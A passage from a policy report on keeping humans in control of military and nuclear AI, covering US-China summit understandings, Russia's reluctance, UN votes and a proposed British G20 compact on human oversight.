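ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the two countries agreed at the Washington summit to set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) describes the summit as launching the AI dialogue, although officials had held a first round in Geneva in 2024.

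Such a channel could help in situations that the Lima sentence does not cover. If a software fault sent an American drone toward a Chinese base, an American officer could call and explain before anyone treated it as an attack. This would work only if the Chinese officer answered and believed the explanation. The channel's value therefore depends on regular use in peacetime, which the announcements cannot guarantee.

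Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a regional summit in Shenzhen, China. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

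On this account, the Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima statement because it covers all major military operations, which would surely include a nuclear strike. But "involved" is weaker than the Lima statement's "control." In the hypothetical case of the satellite summary, for example, an officer who forwards a computer's recommendation is involved in the decision that follows. Bessent also spoke of decisions that the technology "makes" with humans involved, whereas software is usually expected to support decisions that humans make.

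The name of the technology adds another uncertainty. Bessent spoke of "SI," for "super intelligence." According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said in September that the two leaders had agreed to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence." It may be only a new name, but taken literally it could exclude a small program that classifies infrared images, even though such a program could start a false alarm. The Lima sentence avoids this problem because it does not name a technology.

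Bessent's remarks are an American official's description of a private conversation, so they are weaker evidence than the two matching readouts from Lima. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the arrangement will work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the understanding in writing.

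### Russia and the other nuclear powers

Heather Williams, who moderated the CSIS debate, said in January 2025 that Russia had historically been reluctant to sign a human-in-the-loop statement. She suggested raising the subject if Trump and Vladimir Putin restarted arms control talks.

Perimeter may explain some of Russia's reluctance, but probably not all of it. Officers reportedly still take the system's last step, so Russia could argue that Perimeter already complies with the loosely worded sentence from Lima. Russia may also dislike endorsing a principle that its rivals wrote, or want something in return. Russia's absence matters more than most countries' because of the size of its arsenal.

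Russia also opposed rules on conventional autonomous weapons during United Nations talks in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that opposition from major arms producers, including the United States and Russia, led to a weaker outcome that left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. The talks show how reluctant both governments are to accept binding limits on military AI, although they did not deal with nuclear command.

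The two countries have taken a similar position on nuclear command itself. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. It passed by a wide margin, but the United States and Russia were among the few countries that voted against it. The United States had already promised to keep a human in the loop, so its vote was not an endorsement of automated launch. The vote suggests that it prefers to make such commitments alone or with selected partners, where it can choose the wording.

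Countries without nuclear weapons have continued to press the issue. In October 2026 the United Nations announced an initiative on the military uses of AI (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026). At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. They went further than the Lima statement by also warning about building AI and other new technologies into nuclear command systems (Lederer, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*, 2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

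Britain may raise the subject at the G20, which more of those states attend. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is about AI in general, so nuclear command would most naturally come under the part on human oversight.

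Six of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and India) belong to the G20, so a joint G20 statement on nuclear decisions would be more significant than one from two presidents. But the G20 works by consensus, so Russia could block anything it disliked, and the easiest text to agree on would probably be as narrow as the one from Lima. Britain could instead propose the 2022 wording, which it has already accepted and which also covers the information behind a decision. China has never endorsed that wording, so its response would show whether it is willing to go beyond what Xi accepted in 2024.
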